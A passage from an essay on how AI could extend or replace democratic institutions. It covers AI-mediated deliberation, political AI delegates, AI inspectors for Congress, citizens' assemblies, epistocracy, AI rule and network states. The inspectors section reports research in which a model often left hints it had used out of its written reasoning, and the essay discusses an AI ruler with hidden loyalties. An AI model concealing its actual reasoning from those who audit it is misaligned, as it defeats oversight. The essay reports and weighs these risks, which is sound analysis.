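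The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose after people used the machine but not after they simply exchanged opinions. This doesn't show that they reached better answers, since a group can also agree on a mistake.

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test a more representative group, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 members (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*). The main results held up. But no council or parliament had agreed to consider the assembly's statements, so the study could not show how people behave when the outcome affects their taxes or jobs.

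It is also unclear how much time such a system would save. Tessler and colleagues describe how public consultation in the United States took 20 years to produce a widely praised formula for allocating donated kidneys. An AI mediator that writes in seconds would shorten only part of that time, because officials would still have to gather evidence and agree to act.

### Criticism and later studies

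Some critics think the researchers measured the wrong things. An article in Communications of the ACM objects that they left out respect, trust and empathy between participants, who never dealt with one another directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that people need to be able to trace and contest how a system has represented them, not just agree with the final statement. These objections matter most where people have to go on living together, and less for a quick consultation on bus routes.

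People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the DeepMind results with a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. The effect was strongest among people already sceptical of AI. The respondents had seen only descriptions, not what a real system wrote, so some might change their minds after trying one. But if sceptics were half the population and joined half as often as everyone else, they would make up only a third of the participants.

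Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI speeds up the mediator's work but leaves people with as much to read and write as before. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for their users instead.

### Agents that follow politics for their user

Andrew Hall's *Building Political Superintelligence* proposes giving everyone an AI delegate. A user would tell it what she cares about, and it would read city council and school board minutes, warn her about decisions that affect her, and track what her representatives do between elections. It could also claim benefits and send comments to regulators in her name. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further and proposes that each citizen's agent vote on every bill. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents and vote themselves whenever they liked. As with Schneier's pocket device,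 the problem is that few of them would know what their agents had voted for.

Some evidence suggests that AI can predict people's political choices. In 2024 Jairo Gudiño and colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models' predictions of people's other choices were more accurate than predictions based on the assumption that each person always agreed with their preferred candidate.

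Hall's own experiments were less encouraging. He had an AI system recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. Its recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. In another experiment, agents given repetitive work changed the political views they expressed. When he asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

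Votes that a bill's wording can easily flip are more dangerous than random errors. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support a bill. If one agent in ten votes the wrong way at random, the bill still gets 51.6 percent, because most errors cancel out. But if somebody words the bill so that one in twenty of its supporters' agents votes against it, and none of its opponents' agents votes for it, support falls to 49.4 percent and the bill fails.

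Lavi recognises the danger of manipulation and would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change. The reply on privacy is weaker. Lavi suggests that people now care less about keeping their politics private, and might not need that privacy if power were widely shared. But a secret ballot also makes it hard to sell a vote, because sellers cannot prove how they voted, and an agent's records could provide that proof.

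An agent that only advises is much safer than one that acts for its user. If it sends a misleading warning about the school board, its user can check the minutes or ask a neighbour before doing anything.

### Inspectors that work for the legislature

Since 1978, inspectors general in American federal agencies have reported waste and lawbreaking to Congress. But they belong to the executive branch, and the president can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

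In *Rapid fire governance*, Fisher proposes AI inspectors that would work for Congress after Congress and the executive branch had both vetted them for impartiality. They would check the records of the executive's AI agents, including their written reasoning, for violations of the law. Similar inspectors would audit AI companies and, if they found nothing wrong, erase what they had learned to protect trade secrets.

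An inspector that reads everything will also raise many false alarms. Suppose government agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are unlawful. If the inspector catches 99 percent of the unlawful actions and wrongly flags one lawful action in a thousand, it will report 99 real violations and about 10,000 false ones. Congress would need many more staff to sort the reports, or a second system that it would also have to trust.

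The records might also be misleading. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may be more forthcoming about their reasoning, but inspectors would do better to check what an agent did than to rely on its explanation.

### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens can also delegate to one another. Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send invitations to thousands of random addresses. They then hold a lottery among the people who accept, to select a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts, discuss the issue over several weekends and vote on recommendations. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies and similar bodies by 2021. The lottery makes it hard to buy influence in advance, though people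 who accept the invitation may be more interested in politics than those who don't.

Assemblies have seldom had the final say. France's climate convention of 150 people made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and the government weakened others. The Irish arrangement leaves the decision with the whole electorate. Voters followed an assembly's recommendation to legalise abortion in a 2018 referendum, but in 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes that stemmed from another assembly's work.

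Assemblies are slow, but DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes this as partly an advantage because it gives people time to reach legitimate decisions. Assemblies could still help in an emergency if they did their work beforehand. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly set limits within which officials may act quickly, and that assemblies later review whether the officials acted legitimately. AI could also make assemblies cheaper to run. Fisher imagines millions of them meeting at once, where AI handles the logistics and members have plenty of time because machines do their jobs.

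The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers pay too much attention to temporary groups such as assemblies, and should study how AI affects the lasting publics that shape how people behave together. An assembly disbands after it reports, and somebody else has to keep pressure on the government.

### Who would obey a global assembly?

Landemore and Tang's September 2026 proposal for a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI depends on the AI race being like a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases a hare only for fear that the others will do so first. Landemore and Tang therefore think that companies and governments need reassurance more than a world regulator. Inspectors would verify that each company was keeping to the agreed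 pace, and a witness whom all sides trusted would vouch for it.

Reassurance that rivals will slow down could persuade a company to do the same. Suppose five companies each get 4 points if they all slow down. A company that races gets 3 points whatever the others do, and one that slows down while any other races gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the chance that all four rivals will slow down is above 75 percent. If each rival is 90 percent likely to slow down, independently of the others, that chance is only 66 percent. If inspections raise each rival's likelihood to 95 percent, the chance rises to 81 percent and slowing down becomes the better choice.

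Reassurance fails if racing alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. A company that would get 5 points from being the only one to race will race even if it is certain its rivals have slowed down. Landemore and Tang believe a temporary lead is worth less than that because it might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their proposal therefore works only on governments and companies that share this fear.

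Nobody would be legally bound to obey the assembly. Landemore acknowledged this limit a month earlier in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, where she proposed a broader public process to write a global constitution for AI. She compares the constitution's force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint research or chip supplies. That would be a serious threat to a small country, but much less of one to the United States, which already decides who may buy many of the best chips.

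If an assembly of 100 matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. American voters might well ask why their companies should follow its decisions. Almost any global democracy would face this difficulty, even if its members were chosen by lottery. An assembly can still inform governments without having authority over them. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that they are meant to assess evidence and build agreement. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to be part of international AI governance.

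### Grading how much power a process transfers

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers the Democracy Levels, a scale for judging such proposals by how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The paper's example is a set of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | Who makes the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
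| L0 | The company alone |
| L1 | The company, after hearing the public's recommendations |
| L2 | The public process writes the rules, and the company can amend or veto them only in ways fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The public process, with no veto |
| L4 | As L3, and the process starts automatically, for example before each new model's release |
| L5 | As L4, and democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

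Most experiments by AI companies are near the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for a model. It trained a research model on the results and used one of the principles in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues describe this as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Meta's forums on AI are also at L1. The Habermas Machine trials would be at L0 because they did not inform any official decision. Landemore's global consultation would probably start at L1, unless companies or governments promised more.

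A process can reach a high level without being democratic in other ways. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, because Meta must carry out those rulings, but its members do not represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and well informed, and whether the organisation can bind itself. They warn that moving up the scale too early could commit an organisation to a badly made decision.

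The scale also applies separately to each kind of decision, so a company could let the public set its chatbot's tone at L3 while keeping decisions about releasing dangerous models at L0. Ovadya and colleagues consider the objection that governments should simply regulate AI, and reply that companies can act faster and that AI crosses borders. That is a good reason to experiment inside companies, but only a law could stop a company from handing over just the decisions it cares least about.

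### Could AI flood the ballot?

The political scientist David Altman warns that AI could make direct democracy easier to use but worse. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) opens with a fictional scenario set in a European country in 2029. A secretly funded campaign uses AI to draft a ballot initiative for mass deportations, direct volunteers to likely supporters and fill online forums with fake citizens. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote, and violent protests follow.

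The argument behind the scenario is that the effort required used to limit which proposals reached a vote. A group needed lawyers to draft a valid proposal and an organisation to collect hundreds of thousands of signatures. AI can do the drafting and choose which doors volunteers should knock on. It can also give each voter a different argument, so that citizens no longer debate the same proposal. Unions and community groups, which work at human speed, would struggle to reply.

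People flooded a public process before they had such tools. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet service, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Anyone could submit a comment under any name. Ballot initiatives are better protected where officials check signatures against the electoral roll, because AI cannot create registered voters. It might still persuade real voters to sign, though the earlier evidence suggests changing people's opinions is harder than Altman implies.

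Even honest initiatives could become too numerous. If a voter needs 20 minutes to understand each one, a ballot with 10 takes a little over three hours and a ballot with 100 takes about 33 hours. Many people would then hand the job to an AI agent or stop voting.

Altman would legally require labels on AI-generated political material, though he accepts that people can already remove digital watermarks. He would also punish those who run large fake campaigns and give civic groups publicly funded AI tools for checking claims. Perhaps his most practical idea is a compulsory delay between an initiative qualifying for the ballot and the vote. In Switzerland, which uses initiatives more than almost any other country, this often takes several years. A delay gives up some of the speed that AI offers, but citizens could still use AI to prepare more thoroughly while they wait.

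### Relying on the companies that supply the models

Nearly all these tools depend on a few AI companies. Hall, who advises Meta and other technology businesses, asks what would happen if a user told her agent to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on. The company could change the agent's behaviour without telling her. He wants agents to owe users something like a lawyer's duty to a client, with technical safeguards that would reveal any breach.

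Landemore's global consultation would rely on the same companies because only they can reach enough people. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral. The Economist, which she cites, compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey and found that their values were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She proposes using several models together, publishing regional differences and letting assemblies of people correct the result later. She notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. But American women waited 131 years after the Constitution took effect for a nationwide right to vote, so it would be safer to set a date for the correction in advance.

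*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. It finds that the teams shared assumptions they rarely stated, and suggests that other forms of participation might come from outside the technology industry.

Another answer is to use open models. Fisher wants citizens to have AI systems whose training data and methods anyone can examine, even if these are less capable than the best private ones. A city could run such a model on its own computers, where the developer could not alter it remotely. This would not remove every bias. Hall found that AI models advised left-wing voters in Japan to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could access the party's website but very little from established newspapers. An open model with access to the same sources might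 well give the same advice.

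## Should democracy be extended or replaced?

Assemblies, AI advisers and limits on power all leave citizens with the final say, at least formally. Some critics of democracy would instead give it to well-informed voters or an AI system, or let people leave for private communities with rulers of their own choosing.

### Votes only for the competent

Epistocracy means rule by the knowledgeable. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) defends a moderate form of it by comparing voters with jurors. He argues that if a jury ignores the evidence, or convicts a man because he is a Muslim, no government should enforce the verdict, even if the man is guilty. In his view, high-stakes decisions that a government imposes by force must be made competently and reasonably, by competent and reasonable people. He applies this to elections because a bad government can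 start a war or turn a recession into a depression. Each vote is a small share of power over everyone else, and Brennan questions why ignorant people should have that power.

Brennan would keep elections and parliaments but let people vote only if they could show they were competent. Democracies already exclude children on this ground. He doesn't claim the result would be perfectly just. People who failed the test might have reasonable objections to it, and Estlund's argument against rule by experts relies on objections like these. Brennan considers excluding them a smaller injustice than exposing everyone to incompetent voters. He also expects better decisions, though he admits nobody knows for sure.

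The comparison with juries supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Courts pick jurors by lot and remove the obviously biased ones, but they don't look for the best informed. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that there is no way to identify competent voters, so epistocracy cannot work in practice. Officials can also use a test to keep people from voting. When Mississippi used literacy tests, before 1965, fewer than 7 percent of eligible black residents were registered to vote. Two years after a federal law suspended the tests, about 60 percent were. An honest government could write a fairer test, but a later government could change it.

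*Building Political Superintelligence*, by Hall, proposes AI delegates. These could advise uninformed voters, which would be a less drastic remedy for ignorance than excluding them. But advice would do little about Brennan's unreasonable voters, who are like jurors who would convict a Muslim defendant whatever the evidence.

### Rule by an AI system

An AI ruler would avoid some of these problems. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* considers rule by an AI system that is more likely than any person or group to make correct decisions, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. For example, a test for voters would probably favour educated and wealthy people, whereas a machine belongs to no social class. It also has no relatives to favour. It could even escape Dahl's law of time and numbers by talking to ten million citizens for an hour each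 on the same day. If its decisions were better, its defenders could say that keeping elections means letting people die for the sake of a procedure.

Such a system might plan the economy too. Soviet planners failed partly because they lacked information. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could process information much better, but doubt that it could collect all of it without markets. People know much about their work and wants that they cannot put into words, and they reveal it by what they choose at a given price. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that some of this information doesn't exist until people choose.

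Goldstein and Salib add a theoretical argument against central planning. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market already reaches a point where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The government can then redistribute money to make the result fairer. Even a perfect planner could at best achieve the same result at lower cost. Real markets fall short of those conditions, so a planner might still do better on some problems, such as pollution. The argument also doesn't rule out an AI ruler that leaves markets alone but decides on taxes, criminal law and war.

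### Dahl's objections to guardians

Dahl called rule by the wise "guardianship", after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, and gave it two chapters in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, he wrote that guardians would have to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it. He doubted that any group had all three. A physicist may know exactly what a warhead does without knowing how many deaths a country should risk to deter an attack.

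An AI system might remove Dahl's doubt about practical knowledge. Human experts usually know only their own field, but one system could perhaps predict the effects of a new tax on health, housing and crime together. Moral knowledge is harder to establish. Economists can compare a forecast with what happened, but no observation shows how many jobs a clean river is worth. If people form some of their values by arguing and choosing, as Hayek thought they formed preferences in markets, an AI system could not know all those values beforehand.

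The worry about virtue also remains, because an AI ruler with no desire for luxury might still have a hidden loyalty to its developer or goals that nobody intended. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) rejects Dahl's arguments that an elite may not act on the moral truth unless the people control it, and that only the people can decide who belongs to the elite. Shaveko concludes that some people inevitably have more of the virtues and skills that government requires.

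That may be true, but somebody still has to choose the guardian. Perhaps voters could choose a good AI system without understanding it, just as patients can choose good surgeons without knowing surgery. But voters who gave a guardian the final say could not take it back if they had chosen badly, whereas a patient can find another surgeon.

Dahl's last objection applies however much the guardian knows. He thought that people learn to decide responsibly by making decisions together, including bad ones, and that guardians would deprive them of the chance. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* similarly argues that no form of epistocracy gives a people as a whole enough opportunity for moral achievement. In 1833 more than a million people in Britain signed petitions against slavery, and Parliament voted to abolish it in most of the empire. They could be proud of this in a way they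 could not have been if a guardian had ordered it. But enslaved people would surely have preferred a guardian to order abolition in 1733. The objection is a good reason to reject an AI ruler that is only slightly more just than a democracy, but a weak one if democracy would prolong a great wrong.

An AI system with the knowledge Dahl thought no group could have would answer only part of his critique of guardianship. People would still need a way to check its values and remove it, and if they could remove it, it would be their agent rather than their guardian.

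### Leaving instead of voting

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, wanted to escape politics altogether. In *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He thought that most voters disliked capitalism, and that the growth of welfare and the extension of the vote to women had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction. He later added that nobody should lose the vote, but that he had little hope voting would improve anything. Fundamentally, he objected that politics interferes with people's lives without their consent. He hoped technology would open up places beyond the reach of politics, on the internet, at sea and eventually in space.

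The entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan offers a more detailed plan in *On Network States*, part of his book *The Network State*. In his plan, an online community forms around a founder and a shared moral idea. Its members pool money to buy buildings around the world, and the community eventually seeks diplomatic recognition from an existing government. Each member signs a contract that software can enforce, so the community could freeze a misbehaving member's deposit and lock him out of its buildings.

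Srinivasan contrasts "51% democracy", in which a majority can outvote everyone else, with "100% democracy", in which everyone has chosen to join and can leave at any time. He thinks any form of government is legitimate if the people under it consent. The founder could therefore rule like the chief executive of Ford, whose employees can resign and so accept managers they did not elect.

Being able to leave helps minorities, because an unhappy member can go without first persuading a majority. But this works only if leaving is easy. Srinivasan accepts that people might want a say in a company like Google, which is very hard to avoid. The same reasoning would apply to a Martian settlement with one supplier of air, or to a community that held a member's home and savings. Children born in either would not have agreed to join.

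The new communities would also depend on the states they hoped to escape. Srinivasan would have the surrounding country handle physical crime until a network state won recognition, which could take a long time. In 2019 the Thai navy removed a floating home that its owners believed was outside Thailand's territorial waters.

Leaving can also impose costs on people who stay. Próspera, a privately run zone on a Honduran island, set many of its own rules under a special law. The Honduran Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the company behind Próspera claimed almost $11 billion in compensation, equal to about two-thirds of the government's annual budget. If the company won, Hondurans who had never joined Próspera would have to pay. The Week's *Network states* reports that the movement's backers are slowly gaining influence.

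### Three arguments for keeping democracy

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy should govern even the far future. Besides the models of commitment and winning coalitions, they rely on three arguments that depend on different conditions.

| Argument for democracy | What it needs | What AI could change | What space settlement could change |
|---|---|---|---|
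| Voters pool their knowledge | Voters who beat chance and make different mistakes | Makes pooling less useful | Little |
| Voters correct errors | Failures that people can see and reverse, and rulers who leave | Could hide failures or keep rulers in office | Makes correction too slow between stars |
| Groups with different values compromise | No group able to impose its will | Could give one group that ability | Lets groups live apart |

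The argument from knowledge goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter has a 55 percent chance of picking the better of two policies, and voters make mistakes independently. The majority in a group of 101 voters will be right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 about 99.9 percent. If each voter has only a 45 percent chance, the majority in the larger group is almost always wrong.

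Goldstein and Salib concede that this argument may weaken. If technology lets one forecaster be right 99 percent of the time, pooling millions of opinions can add very little. AI could also undermine the theorem's other condition. If everyone asks the same AI assistant how to vote, a million votes reflect only one opinion, and the majority is no more accurate than the assistant.

To correct errors, voters don't have to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly. Suppose two countries each choose a bad ruler 30 percent of the time. One removes bad rulers after four years and keeps good ones for eight, so it spends about 18 percent of its time under bad rule. The other lets every ruler stay for life, so it spends 30 percent of its time under bad rule. If people lived for 300 years, a bad ruler in the second country could stay in power for centuries.

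Goldstein and Salib think this argument is stronger when the future is less predictable and a dictator might live much longer. They are right that the need for correction would grow, but people might not remain able to provide it. Citizens might not notice the mistakes of a system like Rost's laboratory authority, and automated police could keep a defeated government in office. Voting also cannot correct a mistake that destroys the society before the next election.

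Compromise has a similar weakness. Goldstein and Salib expect a future with many kinds of minds, which would bring more disagreement and more need for institutions that settle it peacefully. But people compromise partly because they cannot get everything by force. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could defeat all opposition, even if a democracy had developed it.

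Goldstein and Salib dispute a related prediction, that AI could lock in one set of values forever. They say it assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers help prevent one from emerging. This is a fair reply for countries where those checks still work. But in an interview about the paper, they accepted that AI could make autocracy more competitive by supplying loyal officials and soldiers. Compromise therefore depends on other measures that stop any group from becoming dominant.

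Goldstein and Salib also hope that democracy will encourage moral progress, because people have to defend their values to others. Someone who retreats to a desert to protect his beliefs from criticism might die there without followers. Settlement around another star would weaken this argument, because a whole society could avoid criticism for centuries and still prosper. They do not think their case depends much on moral progress, since markets can serve selfish people too.

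Another defence of democracy rests on freedom rather than on how well democracies perform. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) argues that liberals should care about the freedom of future generations as well as present ones. That could be a reason to reject even a very competent AI ruler.

### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take a long time to work out what a good future would be, a period they call the long reflection. MacAskill has written that it might be worth taking many centuries over this before people settle other stars or make any set of values permanent.

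Goldstein and Salib think a long reflection could require very illiberal policies. An economy growing 3 percent a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, and society changes radically along the way. A society that wanted to think for 200 years before any radical change would have to stop even modest growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection just means public debate, liberal societies have been doing that for centuries, and it is unclear what its supporters want to add.

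The best reply is that the reflection could be short. MacAskill suggests in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the process need not take long. An economy growing at 3 percent a year grows by only 16 percent in five years, so a five-year reflection would not require a halt to growth. People would still need time to consider the AI's conclusions. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people would accept conclusions very different from their own, and forcing people to accept them would end democracy.

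Society could also pause only the decisions that are hardest to undo. For example, the economy could keep growing while people waited to claim other stars. A ban on such claims would limit freedom, but countries have banned mining in Antarctica since 1998 and few people consider that illiberal. Forethought would put expiry dates on all major new laws and institutions, not only on space claims, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years.

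### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career. Such a society might be rich, peaceful and safe from catastrophe, with its options still open. MacAskill thinks aiming for viatopia gives more guidance than solving urgent problems one at a time, which does not help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make it safer.

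Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib worry that this definition could justify a coup. In their example, a coup by a small group with good morals has a 20 percent chance of producing a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, while democracy would certainly produce one worth 45 percent. The coup's expected value is only 10 percent of the maximum, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia.

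MacAskill has a good answer to this example. The 50 percent threshold only defines a word, and it doesn't imply that people should take whatever risk is needed to reach it. The definition rests on expected value, which favours democracy by 45 to 10. He also counts a society's whole history as part of an outcome, so people can hold that a future that began with a coup is never near-best. *Viatopia and Buy-In* adds that supporters should reach a viatopia through compromise among governments, the public and others with a stake in it.

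But if the coup had a 95 percent chance of success, it would be worth 47.5 percent and would beat democracy. That is a problem for anyone who judges institutions only by expected value, as Goldstein and Salib do. Their defence of democracy then depends on the factual claim that coups rarely turn out so well. History strongly supports that claim, but people with a very capable AI adviser might believe their coup would be the exception.

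### A new form of democracy

Other critics want to keep democracy but think adding to existing institutions is too timid. The German journalist Georg Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, argues that AI companies are creating a digital world while parliaments, parties and public administration still work much as they did in the nineteenth century. He thinks technologists are changing society while democrats watch, and he wants politicians and civil society to design new institutions and learn from how the AI companies work.

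Diez takes his main example from Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who describes the company as a place where good ideas can come from anyone, small teams start projects without asking permission, and leaders quickly change direction when they learn something new. A government department could copy some of this by running small trials and ending the ones that fail. But a company can abandon a product more easily than a state can abandon a pension that people have planned their retirement around. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead despite legal warnings and harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

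In *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, Diez and Felix Beer (2026) make the stronger argument that democratic theory has concentrated on public debate and neglected the systems that governments use to gather information, decide and act. A benefits database with no field for special circumstances, for example, can stop an official from making an exception that the law allows. Public ownership does not solve this if citizens cannot see or challenge how the system works. The Dutch tax authority controlled its own risk model, but its officials didn't know why the model had selected the claims they examined.

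Diez's proposals would still extend democracy if citizens could remove the people in charge and undo their decisions. Goldstein and Salib also say that institutions may need radical changes. Diez disagrees with them mainly about whether those changes can start from existing institutions, and Diez's examples do not rule this out.

### When the additions add up

Extensions of democracy that each leave citizens with the final say could take it away when combined. Suppose a country gives AI systems 10 percent of all votes and requires a two-thirds majority to change its limits on wealth and computing power. It also joins a federation with Mars, in which shared rules need a majority on both planets. If all the AI systems vote against a change, human voters need the following majorities to pass it.

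| What people want to change | Human vote needed |
|---|---|
| The government, before the additions | Just over 50% |
| The government, with AI votes | 55.6% |
| A power limit, with AI votes | 74.1% |
| A rule shared with Mars, with AI votes on Earth | 55.6% on Earth, plus a majority on Mars |

Even 70 percent of human voters could not change a power limit, and no US presidential candidate has won that large a share in the past century. Legislators should therefore judge such reforms as a set, and could let two-thirds of human voters change any of the new rules and let each planet leave the federation.

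A special majority for humans is fair only if AI systems have no equal claim to take part. When women gained the vote, men as a group lost the final say, but this extended democracy rather than replacing it, because women had the same claim to it as men. Giving AI systems votes would extend democracy in the same way if they had such a claim, but would give their owners extra votes if they merely served them. An election could not settle which was true, because someone would first have to decide whether AI systems could vote in it, which is an example of the boundary problem.
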